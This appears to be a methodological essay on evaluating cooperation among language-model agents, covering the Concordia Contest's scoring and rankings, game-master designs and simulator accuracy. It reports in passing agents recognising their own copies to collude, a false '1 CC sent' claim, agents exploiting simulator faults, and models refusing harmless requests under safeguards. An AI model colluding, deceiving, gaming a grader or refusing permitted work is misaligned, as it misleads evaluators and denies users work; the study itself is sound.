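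Resident mode has its own weakness, because an agent can do well in it by recognising its copies. Two teams tried something like this. Secret AIgent contained a mechanism for detecting clones, and Sherlock looked for likely colluders and changed strategy depending on whether it seemed to be in resident or visitor mode. They placed only 20th and 23rd of 26 on the main ranking, but a more capable agent might succeed and raise its resident score without benefiting anyone except its copies. An evaluator can catch this by reporting resident and visitor scores separately.

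### Making sure that cooperation pays

The contest's central requirement is that a scenario be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that a focal agent should do well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. When this holds, an evaluator can treat an agent's own success as a sign of cooperation.

Whether it holds depends on the population as much as on the rules. Take an invented, one-day version of the contest's labour dispute. Five workers each decide whether to strike. Anyone who works earns 2 coins, and if at least three strike, the boss gives all five a rise worth 4 coins. The focal worker then gets:

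| Other workers on strike | Focal worker strikes | Focal worker works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 6 |

Striking is the better choice only if exactly two others strike. With three or four loyal strikers, the focal worker does best as a free rider, someone who benefits from a joint effort without contributing. So an evaluator who adds friendly co-players to encourage cooperation may end up rewarding free riding. Persuasion matters when there is only one other striker. Neither choice then earns more than 2 coins, but an agent that talks a second colleague into striking can join them and earn 4.

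Repetition can change these incentives, because co-workers may remember a free rider the next day. But Smith and colleagues claim only that defecting "typically" reduced individual performance, which is weaker than "if and only if". An evaluator can test the stronger claim by running a scripted free rider through every scenario. If the free rider outscores a cooperator in a scenario, that scenario isn't cooperation-eliciting with that population.

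The organisers wrote background players to resemble familiar human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and conditional cooperators. They also put uncooperative populations into some of the final scenarios to see whether agents could protect themselves. This is sensible to test, but it means the overall score mixes skill at cooperating with skill at avoiding exploitation.

### Five substrates and fourteen held-out scenarios

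The organisers tagged each substrate with the abilities they expected it to demand:

| Substrate | What happens | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
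| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance and have to satisfy their own people | Negotiation, persuasion |

Teams developed their agents on public scenarios and could submit a version for scoring every 24 hours. The organisers then evaluated the final agents on 14 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. Smith and colleagues compare this to the split between training and test data in machine learning. They also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance", because teams had to design an agent without knowing the setting, its partners or its character's life story.

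The held-out scenarios varied the time, the place, the number of players and the co-players, but they came from the same five substrates. A team that had studied haggling in Fruitville knew some kind of haggling would probably return. The contest therefore tested whether agents could handle new versions of familiar problems. Testing them on an unfamiliar kind of problem would require holding out a whole substrate.

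All agents ran on Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. Teams submitted only the scaffold, the code around the model that supplies memory, does arithmetic or selects its prompts. The third-placed agent, for example, had the model score the loss for each possible action from 0 to 10, then chose the action with the smallest expected loss. Because every team used the same model, none could win by paying for a better one, and differences in score reflected the scaffolds.

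Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024, so the results can't show how well agents on current models cooperate. Even the ranking of the scaffolds may not hold for them, because a scaffold that helps a weak model with arithmetic may not help a strong one. Teams named the model's limitations as their hardest problem. For example, some agents' actions didn't match what they had just said in conversation, which looks the same as deliberately breaking a promise in a contest that tests promise-keeping.

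It is less clear which model ran the game master. Smith and colleagues say that reproducing the work requires only access to Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that this small model also ran the game master. Readers can check this in the public contest code, version 1.8.9 of Concordia. If Gemma did run the game master, some low scores may be due to a weak game master misinterpreting a good plan.

The software also changed while teams were using it. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* lists a new way to configure the game master for conversations on 19 October 2024, during the development phase, and a fix within the next ten days to how Concordia drew multiple-choice answers from models on one hosting service. Several teams later reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting, meaning that teams had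 tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios. But the uncooperative populations in the final scenarios or the software changes could also have lowered scores. Running an untuned baseline agent on both sets of scenarios with the same software would help to separate these explanations. If the baseline's score dropped as far as the others', overfitting wouldn't be the main cause.

The contest code also predates the redesign that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced as Concordia 2.0. Rerunning the test with the old agents on the new library therefore changes the game master.

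### What the score counted

Smith and colleagues describe the score in three ways. Their formal protocol uses the share of agents in the population that play jointly cooperative strategies. The designers sort strategies into cooperative and uncooperative in advance, so they don't have to compare one person's welfare with another's. The appendix bases scores on individual returns and also describes a separate reward model, a language model that scored the game master's outcomes.

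The second and third descriptions are compatible, since a language model could read an outcome and work out an agent's payoff from it. The first describes a different quantity. Suppose four of the five workers strike and the focal agent free-rides by going to work. Its choice lowers the share of cooperators from 100% to 80%, which reduces its score under the first description, but raises its own return from 4 coins to 6, which increases its score under the other two.

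The contest seems to have used returns. The call for entries had promised a ranking by average returns, and Smith and colleagues rescaled the raw scores using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum. Shares would hardly need rescaling because they already lie between 0 and 1. Some raw scores were also minus infinity, which is impossible for a share. It is unclear from the paper whether a fixed formula or a language model produced the numbers, and the answer may differ between substrates, because the appendix calls scoring "highly contextual to each environment". Finding out would require tracing the calculation through the version 1.8.9 code for each substrate, which is worth doing before relying on the scores.

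Smith and colleagues replaced each infinite score with the lowest possible score for its scenario, but they don't explain where the infinite scores came from. Their source is worth checking, because if failed runs produced them, technical faults counted as the worst possible play.

### An average of 0.426

After rescaling, the lowest possible score in each scenario is 0 and the highest is 1. Agents scored 0.426 on average, with a standard error of 0.005. Average scores varied widely between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one of them.

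The score of 0.426 means 43% of perfect cooperation only if a fully cooperative group would score 1. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can earn at most 50 points, by exploiting an unconditional cooperator in every round. On that scale, two players who always cooperate score 30/50, or 0.6 each. When two merchants bargain over a fixed gain, every coin one wins is lost to the other, so their average can't exceed 0.5. Smith and colleagues call the figure evidence of considerable room for progress. They are probably right, but nobody can tell how much room there is without knowing what a fully cooperative group would score in each scenario.

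The small standard error presumably describes only the variation within the scenarios that the organisers ran. Some scenarios were so much easier than others that a different set of 14 could have produced a noticeably different average.

A comparison with a simple agent is easier to interpret. The contest's reference point was the "rational agent", a preset agent in the Concordia library. Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 submissions did better than the best baseline, and the rational agent came 16th on the main ranking. Most of those 15 leads were too small to rule out chance. Smith and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between scenarios, and found only five agents that were clearly better than the rational agent. A team could therefore work on a scaffold for two months and produce an agent that was hard to distinguish from the one that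 came with the software.

### Whether low scores reveal missing skills

The main substantive finding is that agents did worse in scenarios tagged with persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Each of these tags lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The contest uses "discouraging antisocial behaviour" to mean enforcing norms, for example by penalising a player who cheats.

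Smith and colleagues treat this pattern as support for the contest's construct validity, meaning how well a score measures the property it is named after. If the scenarios test cooperative abilities that the agents lack, agents should score lower in scenarios that demand more of those abilities. The organisers assigned the tags before the competition began, so they couldn't have fitted them to the results.

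This argument is partly convincing, but the same pattern would appear if the tagged scenarios were harder for some other reason. A persuasion scenario may have longer conversations, more characters or more chances for the game master to make a mistake. A small model could score badly in such a scenario because it loses track of who said what.

These explanations are hard to separate because the design has eight tags and only five substrates. Convention following appears only in Reality Show, so its apparent effect could come from anything else unusual about that substrate. Persuasion appears in every substrate except Haggling, so estimating its effect largely means comparing Haggling with the rest. Coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination, and always together. Unless the organisers also varied the tags between scenarios of the same substrate, no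 statistical method can determine from these data which of the three caused a low score.

Smith and colleagues also estimated an ability profile for each agent, using a statistical model that infers hidden abilities from an agent's scores on tasks with different demands. In these profiles, persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational agent, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But the analysis kept only tags that correlated negatively with score, so that every remaining tag would mark greater difficulty. The profiles therefore can't be used as further evidence that the tags mark difficulty. If someone attached eight meaningless tags to the scenarios at random, about four would correlate negatively with score by chance, and dropping the others would leave a set of tags that all seemed to make scenarios harder.

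This filtering doesn't affect the earlier result, which used all the tags. A model given the tags, the substrate and the agent's role usually predicted scores on unseen data better than the agent's average score did. That shows that the tags carry information about which scenarios are hard, though not about why. For some agents, the average predicted better. The published profiles cover only agents whose scores the model predicted reasonably well.

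A better test would change one demand and keep the rest of the scenario the same. In the strike scenario, the evaluator could write one version in which the undecided colleague joins when asked and another in which she joins only after hearing a good reason. Because the length, cast and payoffs would be the same, a lower score in the second version would be much better evidence of weak persuasion. The evaluator could also measure the agents' persuasiveness outside the contest. Agents that persuade well elsewhere should have the largest advantage in the second version, which we would not expect if that version were just harder in general.

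### Five rules for ranking the same agents

The call for entries promised a ranking by average returns, but the contest's main ranking used Elo, a rating system from chess. Smith and colleagues explain that randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare. Elo needs only to know which of two agents did better. It gives each agent a rating *R* and predicts that agent A will beat agent B with probability

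*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

After each comparison, the winner takes rating points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one.

Megamind led the evaluation phase with a rating of 1588, and the agent in last place had 1412. On the usual chess scale, Megamind would be expected to beat the last agent in about 73% of comparisons. It would be expected to beat the fourth-place agent, Cgcal, rated 1564, in about 53%. A few different results could easily reverse a lead that small.

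Smith and colleagues also applied methods from the theory of voting, in which each scenario acts like a voter who ranks the agents by their scores:

- Copeland's method looks at each pair of agents and gives a point to the one that more voters prefer, or half a point to each if they tie.
- Ranked Pairs also looks at majorities, but starts with the most decisive. It accepts them one by one and skips any that would contradict those it has already accepted.
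- Iterative Maximal Lotteries allows for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It gives agents in such a cycle shares of first place, removes them and repeats the procedure for the rest.
- Evaluation without Aggregation, which Smith and colleagues call experimental, doesn't average an agent's repeated runs of a scenario. Each run votes separately.

The five submissions that went on to the final, and the baseline, placed as follows. An equals sign marks a tie.

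| Agent | Elo | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without aggregation | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

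Cgcal, written by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won the contest. It tried to find common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit. Its place in the evaluation phase ranged from joint 2nd to 13th, depending on the ranking rule. If the organisers had taken only the top five by Ranked Pairs, or by Evaluation without Aggregation, Cgcal wouldn't have reached the final.

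Averaging may explain part of Cgcal's fall to 13th. Suppose one agent scores 0.5 in each of three runs, and another scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The second has the higher average, 0.57, but the first wins two of the three runs. An agent that ranks high because of occasional large gains will drop when each run counts as a separate vote. It would be easy to check Cgcal's individual runs for this pattern. The choice between the two rules depends on the purpose of the test, since a user who relies on an agent once may care more about the typical run than about the average.

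The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. According to the text, Cgcal never ranked among the top five during evaluation, but the tables put it there under three of the five rules. The text also describes the top three agents as consistent across all ranking methods, but in the evaluation phase only Megamind was in the top three every time. One passage says the top six agents advanced, while others say five. The tables suggest that five submissions advanced and the rational agent joined them, because the submission in sixth place by Elo doesn't appear in the final.

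There is also reason to doubt the Ranked Pairs column. Megamind's Copeland score of 25 means that it beat each of the 25 other agents. With the same votes, it must also win outright under Ranked Pairs, because no accepted result can place another agent above it. Yet the published table has Megamind tied with Super Agent. The scores in that table add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents and therefore the total that Copeland's method always produces. The table may be a second Copeland count based on differently prepared data. If so, Cgcal's 8th place results from the data preparation and is not evidence about how Ranked Pairs affects the ranking.

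### A different winner in the final

Megamind ranked first by Elo in the evaluation phase and would have won if the contest had stopped there. In the final, where the agents played with one another, it came last, below even the baseline. The ranking rule was the same in both phases, so it can't explain the fall, but the co-players had changed. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and this may have worked better against the organisers' background players than against other strong entrants. Chance may also explain some of the fall, and only repeated finals could show how much.

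All the methods agreed on the top three in the final, but not on the bottom. Copeland's method, Ranked Pairs and Iterative Maximal Lotteries each placed Megamind fourth and the rational agent last. Unlike a majority rule, Elo is sensitive to the size of each majority. In an invented example where every pair of agents meets in 100 comparisons, Megamind beats each of the other two agents outside the top three 51 times but wins only 20 times against each of the top three, for a total of 162 wins. The other two each win 40 times against each of the top three, for a total of about 220. Copeland's method would still put Megamind fourth because it won both of the close contests, while a rating based on total wins would put it last. The published results have the same pattern.

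Rankings also depend on who else enters. Suppose three agents beat one another in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, so that each wins half its matches. If somebody enters a second copy of rock, paper wins two of its three matches and scissors only one, although neither has changed. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, propose a rating method that such copies can't affect. The problem is practical for a contest like this, where two entrants had "loss aversion" in their names and several others reasoned about what their partners believed. Repeated scenarios have a similar effect under the voting rules. If five of the 14 scenarios involve haggling and one involves a strike, haggling gets five times as many votes as the strike.

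Finally, a ranking can work against the behaviour the contest wants to encourage. A constant defector outscores a tit-for-tat player, so it would win a comparison within the episode, though both would have earned far more by cooperating. An evaluator can avoid this by running each agent separately in the same scenario with the same co-players and comparing their scores. One team described its agent's strategy as adversarial and the environment as "zero-sum", though the organisers had designed the scenarios for mutual gain. Other participants complained that Elo sometimes didn't match their intuitions about cooperation. An evaluator who needs a ranking should choose the rule before seeing any results and publish the scores for each scenario and mode, so that readers can apply a different rule.

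## Choosing which outcomes the language model settles and which code settles

Finding out whether a formula or a language model produced the scores in the Concordia Contest requires tracing them through old code. An evaluator who builds a new test can decide in advance whether code or a language model will determine the scores and everything that happens during an episode. At one extreme, a language model resolves every action in prose. At the other, the world is an ordinary text-based computer game in which agents choose among moves that a programmer has defined. In a hybrid, the model interprets what an agent writes and code updates the state of the world.

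### What each design costs and allows

The prose design is the quickest to build, because its rules are a few paragraphs of instructions, but it is expensive to run. The game master that Vezhnevets and colleagues described in 2023 can call the model several times for each action. At four calls per action, an episode with five players taking 20 turns each needs 400 calls, plus the calls the players make.

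When the language model settles outcomes, agents can attempt anything they can describe, but runs are hard to repeat. The same attempt can end differently, and the company hosting the model can change it between runs. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as simulators in *GlobeBench* and promise only that others can recompute the scores from the saved outputs. Typical faults are forgetting facts, getting sums wrong and making decisions for other players. The model may also refuse to continue. In that study, four Claude models refused 3,696 of the 6,528 requests they received, nearly all because of cybersecurity safeguards that can also block harmless work. A scenario about fraud or sabotage could meet similar refusals.

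Fully coded games, by contrast, are slow to write. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) estimates that writing a simulation takes a team of experts weeks or months. Language models were little help at first. When GPT-4 wrote small text games as programs for *ByteSized32* (2023), only 51% of three-step sequences in those games modelled the physical world accurately. One game made the player put the soil back into a hole before placing the treasure in it. Writing such worlds has probably become much easier since then, and Liu and colleagues could draw on 191 environments from a system that generates them automatically.

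Once the code exists, it costs almost nothing to run, and the same moves with the same random seed give the same result. A program can also check the rules before any agent plays. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that explores up to ten million states of a game to confirm that every event can happen and that the player can both win and lose. The main fault of a coded game is that it lacks moves for some things an agent would sensibly try. It can also have bugs, but they recur the same way each time, so an evaluator can find and fix them.

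In the hybrid, a programmer must define the operations that change the world, but agents can request them in their own words. Rerunning the stored operations reproduces an episode exactly, while having the model interpret the same sentences again may not. When a hybrid goes wrong, it is often because the model chose the wrong operation, which the code then carried out correctly.

### One haggling turn in three designs

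Suppose Ana has ten coins and Ben has eight apples. Ben offers her five apples at two coins each. Ana replies, "I accept, if you add one for free." Ben answers, "We'll see about the sixth. Here, take your five."

In Lombardi and Lenci's scheme, a listener can accept a request, decline it or make a counter-offer. Ana has made a counter-offer, although she used the word "accept". Ben's answer is harder to classify. He may have sold five apples, with or without promising a sixth for later. Or he may have turned down her condition and repeated his first offer, in which case nobody has bought anything yet.

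The difference affects the score. Suppose an apple is worth 3 coins to Ana and 1 coin to Ben, and each player's payoff is their coins plus the value of their apples. Without a sale, Ana has 10 points and Ben has 8. If she buys five apples for 10 coins, they have 15 and 13. If she gets six for the same price, they have 18 and 12. A ruling on one vague sentence can therefore change Ana's payoff by 8 points.

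In the prose design, the model might write, "After some friendly haggling, Ben threw in an extra apple and Ana went home happy." This settles the trade in Ana's favour without mentioning a price. A later call to the model may work out that she paid 10 coins, or it may multiply six apples by two coins and get 12, more than she had.

In the hybrid, the model translates each remark into an operation. Code stores Ben's offer of five apples for 10 coins, then replaces it with Ana's counter-offer of six for 10. If the designer has included "unclear" among the permitted interpretations, the model can choose it for Ben's answer. The code then moves no coins or apples and tells both players that they have no sale yet. Without that option, the model has to guess. If it guesses "accept", the code transfers six apples to Ana and 10 coins to Ben, because Ben has the apples and Ana has the coins. The numbers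 in the record are then consistent, even though Ben never agreed to the sale.

In the coded game, Ana enters an offer of six apples for 10 coins, and Ben has to accept it, reject it or enter another. He can type his remark into a chat window, but it doesn't change the state. This is what each design has stored after his answer:

| | Prose only | Hybrid with an "unclear" option | Fully coded game |
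|---|---|---|---|
| Price | None stated | 10 coins, proposed | 10 coins, proposed |
| Quantity | "An extra apple" | Six, proposed | Six, proposed |
| Is there a deal? | Yes, by implication | No, the counter-offer is open | No, the offer is open until Ben enters a move |
| Who knows? | Whoever the model later supposes | Ana and Ben, from a list of recipients | Ana and Ben, from a list of recipients |
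| Ben's exact words | In a log, if anywhere | Beside the label "unclear" | In the chat log |

The coded game has the cleanest record, but it forces Ben to be clear. He may have been vague on purpose, hoping to get Ana's coins without owing her a sixth apple. Ruling out this tactic is a loss for an evaluator who is interested in how agents mislead each other, but not for one who only wants to know what prices an agent can get.

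### How accurately language models update a text world

Language models often make mistakes about the state of the world, which considerably weakens the case for a prose game master. A 2024 study by Wang and colleagues was the first to measure this. They gave GPT-4 the complete state of a text game, an action and usually a description of the rules, then compared its prediction of the next state with the one the game's code produced. When something had to change, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting the direct results of an action, such as a tap being on (up to 77.1%), than the changes that followed without further action, such as water filling the cup below (up to 49.7%). Many of its errors involved arithmetic.

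According to the study, a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would get ten steps in a row right less than 1% of the time. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that every step changes something and that errors are independent, but it shows why accuracy that seems tolerable for one turn can be useless for a whole episode.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but Saban and colleagues tested newer models in 2026. In their tests, a model reads a history of actions and responses, followed by a final action, and has to predict what the environment returns. The correct answer comes from running the action in real software. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6% of the 1,632 tasks, and the next best model, Grok 4.6, passed 28.1%. The tasks are harder than those used in 2024, so these scores don't show that models have become worse. Many of the histories are hundreds of turns long, and the models have to work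 out the current state themselves. The researchers work for Patronus AI, which offers its own simulator model, but that model came 19th of 20.

Average success was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things it named, and 5.1% when it also changed things it didn't name. The last result matters for social scenarios, where selling the last apples may break a promise to someone else. But nearly all the tasks behind it were long artificial audits that a model failed if it got a single value wrong, and a market scene with a few dozen turns is closer to the shorter tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 40.5% of the 1,192 tasks that depended on something more than 40 turns back, which implies that it passed about 74% of the other 440, and even that is too unreliable for keeping accounts.

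A language model's wrong answers often look plausible. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt at crafting would succeed, although earlier turns had used up the crafting limit. The answer would seem right to anyone who had read only the last action. Liu and colleagues measured this problem by checking the message to the agent separately from the state behind it. They gave seven models the current state and the code for the action, yet accuracy dropped sharply once values had to change. DeepSeek-V3.2 never altered the state when it should have stayed the same. When three to six values had to change, it returned exactly the right message 76.5% of the time but the right state only 8.5% of the time. Ana's purchase falls in this range because it changes two purses, two stocks of apples and the status of an offer.

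The models in that test ran without extended reasoning, and the scoring required an exact match, so a wrong detail such as a clock time can count as an error. The rate of harmful errors is therefore likely to be lower. But when the simulator recorded a transaction wrongly, the player would usually still have received a correct message about it, so nobody in the episode would have had reason to complain.

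Errors can also compound when a model works from its own earlier predictions, as a game master does when it adds event statements to its memory. *CTE-Bench* (2026) had four models simulate software in this way. In the median scenario, the first wrong response came at the second or third call, and after ten calls no model had more than 9.8% of its scenarios fully correct. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) found a much milder decline. Its simulators passed about 96% of state checks in the first five turns and between 89% and 92% after turn 25.

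These results conflict less than they appear to, because the first study counted scenarios without any error and the second counted individual checks. If a simulator has a 96% chance of getting each turn right, and errors are independent, only about 36% of 25-turn episodes will be free of them. The damage from one error depends on whether it carries over into later turns. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested this by planting an invented fact in the state. A model that took its own predicted states as input kept the false fact, while the fact's effect faded in a design that reasoned through the steps without feeding predicted states back in. Keeping a quantity in code, such as the number of coins, also prevents errors in it from carrying over, because the model reads the correct value at every turn, whatever it wrote the turn before.

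Software can supply the right answer in all of these tests. No program can determine whether Ben's remark was a promise, so the tests provide little evidence about a model's social judgement. The test by Yu and colleagues is closest to a game master's work. Models ran role-playing games for ten rounds while code checked whether events met their conditions and variables changed as the rules required. The models, which date from 2024, told engaging stories but often failed to apply the rules consistently, so an evaluator can't use the quality of a game master's prose to judge how well it applies the rules.

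### A formal world with a language model on top

Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, built a hybrid that shows both the strengths of the design and a gap in it. The world is a set of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ana – holds – basket". An operation has three parts: the facts that must already be true (its preconditions), the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. If *w* is the current set of facts, the next set is

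*w*′ = (*w* \ *Del*) ∪ *Add*,

where *w* \ *Del* means the current facts without the deleted ones, and ∪ *Add* means together with the new ones. The code applies an operation only if all its preconditions are in *w*.

The player types a command in ordinary language. A language model first looks for an existing operation that matches it. If there is none, the model writes a new operation, including its preconditions and effects, and the system adds it to the list of operations. This lets players do things the author never thought of while leaving a formal record that others can replay.

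The code checks that the preconditions of those new operations hold, but the model writes the preconditions. Suppose Ana declares that she finds a purse with 20 coins under the stall. The model could write an operation that has no preconditions and gives her 20 coins, and the code would apply it. A formal state guards against contradictions, but the designer also has to restrict which facts a new operation may change to rule out unearned gains like this.

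Clerc and colleagues compared three managers, programs that do the game master's job. The open manager applies the player's action or, at random, an event of its own. The repair manager does the same until the story reaches a dead end, where no operation is possible. It then searches through possible events for a sequence that leads back to an ending. In the character-driven manager, every other character also acts each turn. Each manager ran 100 sessions of a Little Red Riding Hood story in which the player is the hunter. GPT-5 mini played the hunter and also did the managers' language work. The scores run from 0 to 1:

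| | Open | Repair | Character-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's proposals applied unchanged | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Manager's influence on events | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author's planned story preserved | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness (story finishes, turns go through) | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

With the repair manager, 80% of stories reached an ending, compared with 52% with the open manager. Repairing the story suits storytelling, but in a test of strategy, a hunter who kills the wolf too early and leaves the story stuck should face the consequences.

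Even the manager with no random events on the player's turn (top row) applied only 68% of the player's proposals unchanged. Evaluators should record every rejected or altered action, so that they don't blame the player's plan for a failure caused by the manager's ruling.

The study used one story and a simulated player. With 100 sessions per manager, the difference in robustness between the repair and open managers is too large to be chance, but the difference between the open and character-driven managers could be. The study also didn't measure how often the model translated a command into the wrong operation, the error rate an evaluator most needs to know about a hybrid.

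### The case for letting agents try anything

The best reason to accept free-form actions is that a designer can't list every strategy in advance. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to a rival's price cut by demanding that the management punish the rival. A game that only let players set prices and place orders would not have allowed this. Its designers would never have learned that the model was inclined to do it, and the score would have covered only the strategies they had thought of. Clerc and colleagues make a similar point about stories, where accepting free text means the author doesn't have to spell out every action a player might attempt.

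An unforeseen strategy has no known payoff. If Ana claims to be a tax inspector and the game master writes that Ben panics and hands over the apples, her 8 apples reflect what is plausible according to the model. In another run, or with another model, Ben might laugh at her. An agent can also learn which kinds of claim the game master tends to accept. Saban and colleagues warn that training an agent in a faulty simulator rewards it for exploiting the faults.

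Much of this conflict disappears if the game master stops deciding what a player agent could decide. Ben is a player agent, so the game master only has to deliver Ana's claim to him and let him respond. The designer can let players say anything while allowing only coded operations to move coins and apples. This keeps most of the freedom that matters in bargaining, because bargaining strategy consists largely of what people say to each other.

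Physical attempts are harder to settle. If Ana tries to slip an apple into her bag while Ben is looking away, the game master has to decide whether he notices. The model can classify the attempt as a theft, and code can then draw the result at random using odds the designer has fixed, say a 30% chance of success. The odds may be unrealistic, but they are the same for every agent, however well it describes the theft. If an attempt fits no category, it is safest to change nothing, tell the agent that nothing changed, and save the attempt. If several agents try the same thing, the designer can add an operation for it and run all the agents again.

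### What to keep in code

Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that designers who model real societies should write code only for the mechanics critical to their research question and leave open-ended details to the game master. For a test of strategic behaviour, those mechanics are payoffs, holdings, commitments and the record of who has seen what.

Payoffs should come from a formula that the evaluator writes before the first episode, such as the one that gave Ana 15 points for five apples. Its inputs should come from stored values, never from an event statement.

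Holdings are the easiest to protect. In the apple market, the two purses must always hold 10 coins in total, and the two stocks must hold 8 apples in total unless someone eats one. A few lines of code can check these totals after every turn and stop the episode if either total is wrong.

Commitments are harder to divide between the model and code because agents make them in ordinary language. Code can store each one as an entry listing who made it, to whom, what it requires, any condition, when it falls due, and whether it is open, kept, broken or cancelled. The model fills in the entry, and code decides whether Ben has delivered a sixth apple by sunset. If a remark is vague, the evaluator could have the game master ask Ben whether he is making a promise. That produces a clear record, but it stops Ben from staying vague and may alert Ana. It is usually better to store the remark as unclear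 and count a promise as broken only if it was explicit.

The record of who has seen what should be a list of recipients attached to every message and event. In the 2023 version of Concordia, the game master judges whether a player noticed something, so it may leave out a player who was present or reveal a secret. Lombardi and Lenci note that a model which reads a whole conversation has "omniscient knowledge" of it. If the model that writes Ben's observation can see Ana's purse, it may mention that she has exactly 10 coins, and Ben will then bargain with information he should not have. Code can prevent this by giving the model only the facts that Ben is entitled to.

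The environment also has to store hidden facts before anyone asks about them. *From Word to World* (2025) gives the example of a closed drawer, whose contents matter although the text never mentions them. Suppose Ben tells Ana that the apples at the bottom of the crate are fresh. If the environment already stores that they are rotten, and that Ben knows it, he has lied. If it stores nothing about them, the game master will invent their condition when Ana looks, which settles after the fact whether Ben was honest.

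The language model can safely handle the weather, the small talk and the stallholders who have no payoff. It also has to interpret what the players write, and bookkeeping can't make that interpretation reliable. The environment should therefore save each agent's exact words next to the operation the model chose for them, so that someone can later check whether the model recorded "We'll see about the sixth" as a yes.

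## How the record of events can reward or hide strategic conduct

Suppose the game master stores "We'll see about the sixth" as a yes. When Ben keeps his remaining apples that evening, the code marks a broken promise against him, although he carefully avoided making one. The opposite mistake would help him. If he had plainly promised the sixth apple and the game master had treated the remark as small talk, he could have kept the apple without being marked as breaking a promise.

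No game master will record every promise correctly, so an evaluator needs to know whether its mistakes affect all agents equally. Omitting one promise in five at random makes reliable and unreliable agents harder to tell apart, while omitting mainly the vaguely worded promises rewards agents for being vague.

Most of the documented cases come from Emergence World, a simulated town built by Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran the agents in one town, and a mixture of the four ran those in the fifth. Agents act by calling tools, fixed commands for actions such as moving, talking, voting, paying and stealing, and ordinary code carries out most of them. A language model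 called the Town Hall Administrator does part of a game master's job by carrying out the proposals that the agents pass. The researchers work for Emergence AI, and their figures come from one run per town.

The table lists seven ways a record can distort results. "Observed" means somebody documented the fault in a running system. "Inferred" means the fault follows from how game masters work, but there is no direct evidence of it.

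| What goes wrong | Conduct it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A player's claim becomes a stored fact | Confident false claims | Observed in a scorer; inferred for game masters |
| A secret agreement has no field in the record | Collusion | Observed |
| A promise is never stored, so breaking it costs nothing | Promising freely | Missing entries observed; the benefit to the agent inferred |
| The game master turns a conflict into a deal | Stubborn bargaining | Inferred |
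| Private information leaks through shared context | Exploiting what others meant to hide | Inferred; agents have disclosed secrets in other settings |
| The order of resolution decides who wins | Grabbing first | Inferred; one set of vote counts fits it |
| An unreadable action falls back to a default | Whatever the default happens to be | Observed in a scorer; inferred for game masters |

### Claims that become facts

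A game master that keeps its memory as text can easily record a player's claim as fact. Suppose Ana falsely tells Ben that she paid him yesterday. The game master writes, "Ana reminded Ben that she had paid him yesterday." The word "reminded" implies that she did pay. When the model reads this sentence ten turns later, it may treat the debt as settled. Ana then gains from lying confidently, while an agent that said "I think I paid you" would probably have gained nothing. An evaluator can look for this fault by tracing each fact back to where it first appears. If a fact first appears in a player's own speech, and no earlier event or stored value supports it, the game master may have accepted the claim without checking it.

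In the mixed town, an agent called Genome tried to transfer compute credits (CC), the town's currency, but had too few. Two seconds after the transfer failed, Genome told another agent "1 CC sent". Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, though Genome may have missed the error message. Code kept the balances, so the false statement didn't change them. If the world had existed only as prose, the same statement could have been treated as a completed payment.

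The town hall's records were less reliable. The mixed town's agents proposed creating a resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but no such agent appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a welcome letter. The researchers' later audit lists a mention of Lux as misinformation because no agent of that name existed. However, an agent that trusted the town hall's record could have said the same thing in good faith, so the false entry may have both misled the agents and made one of them appear dishonest.

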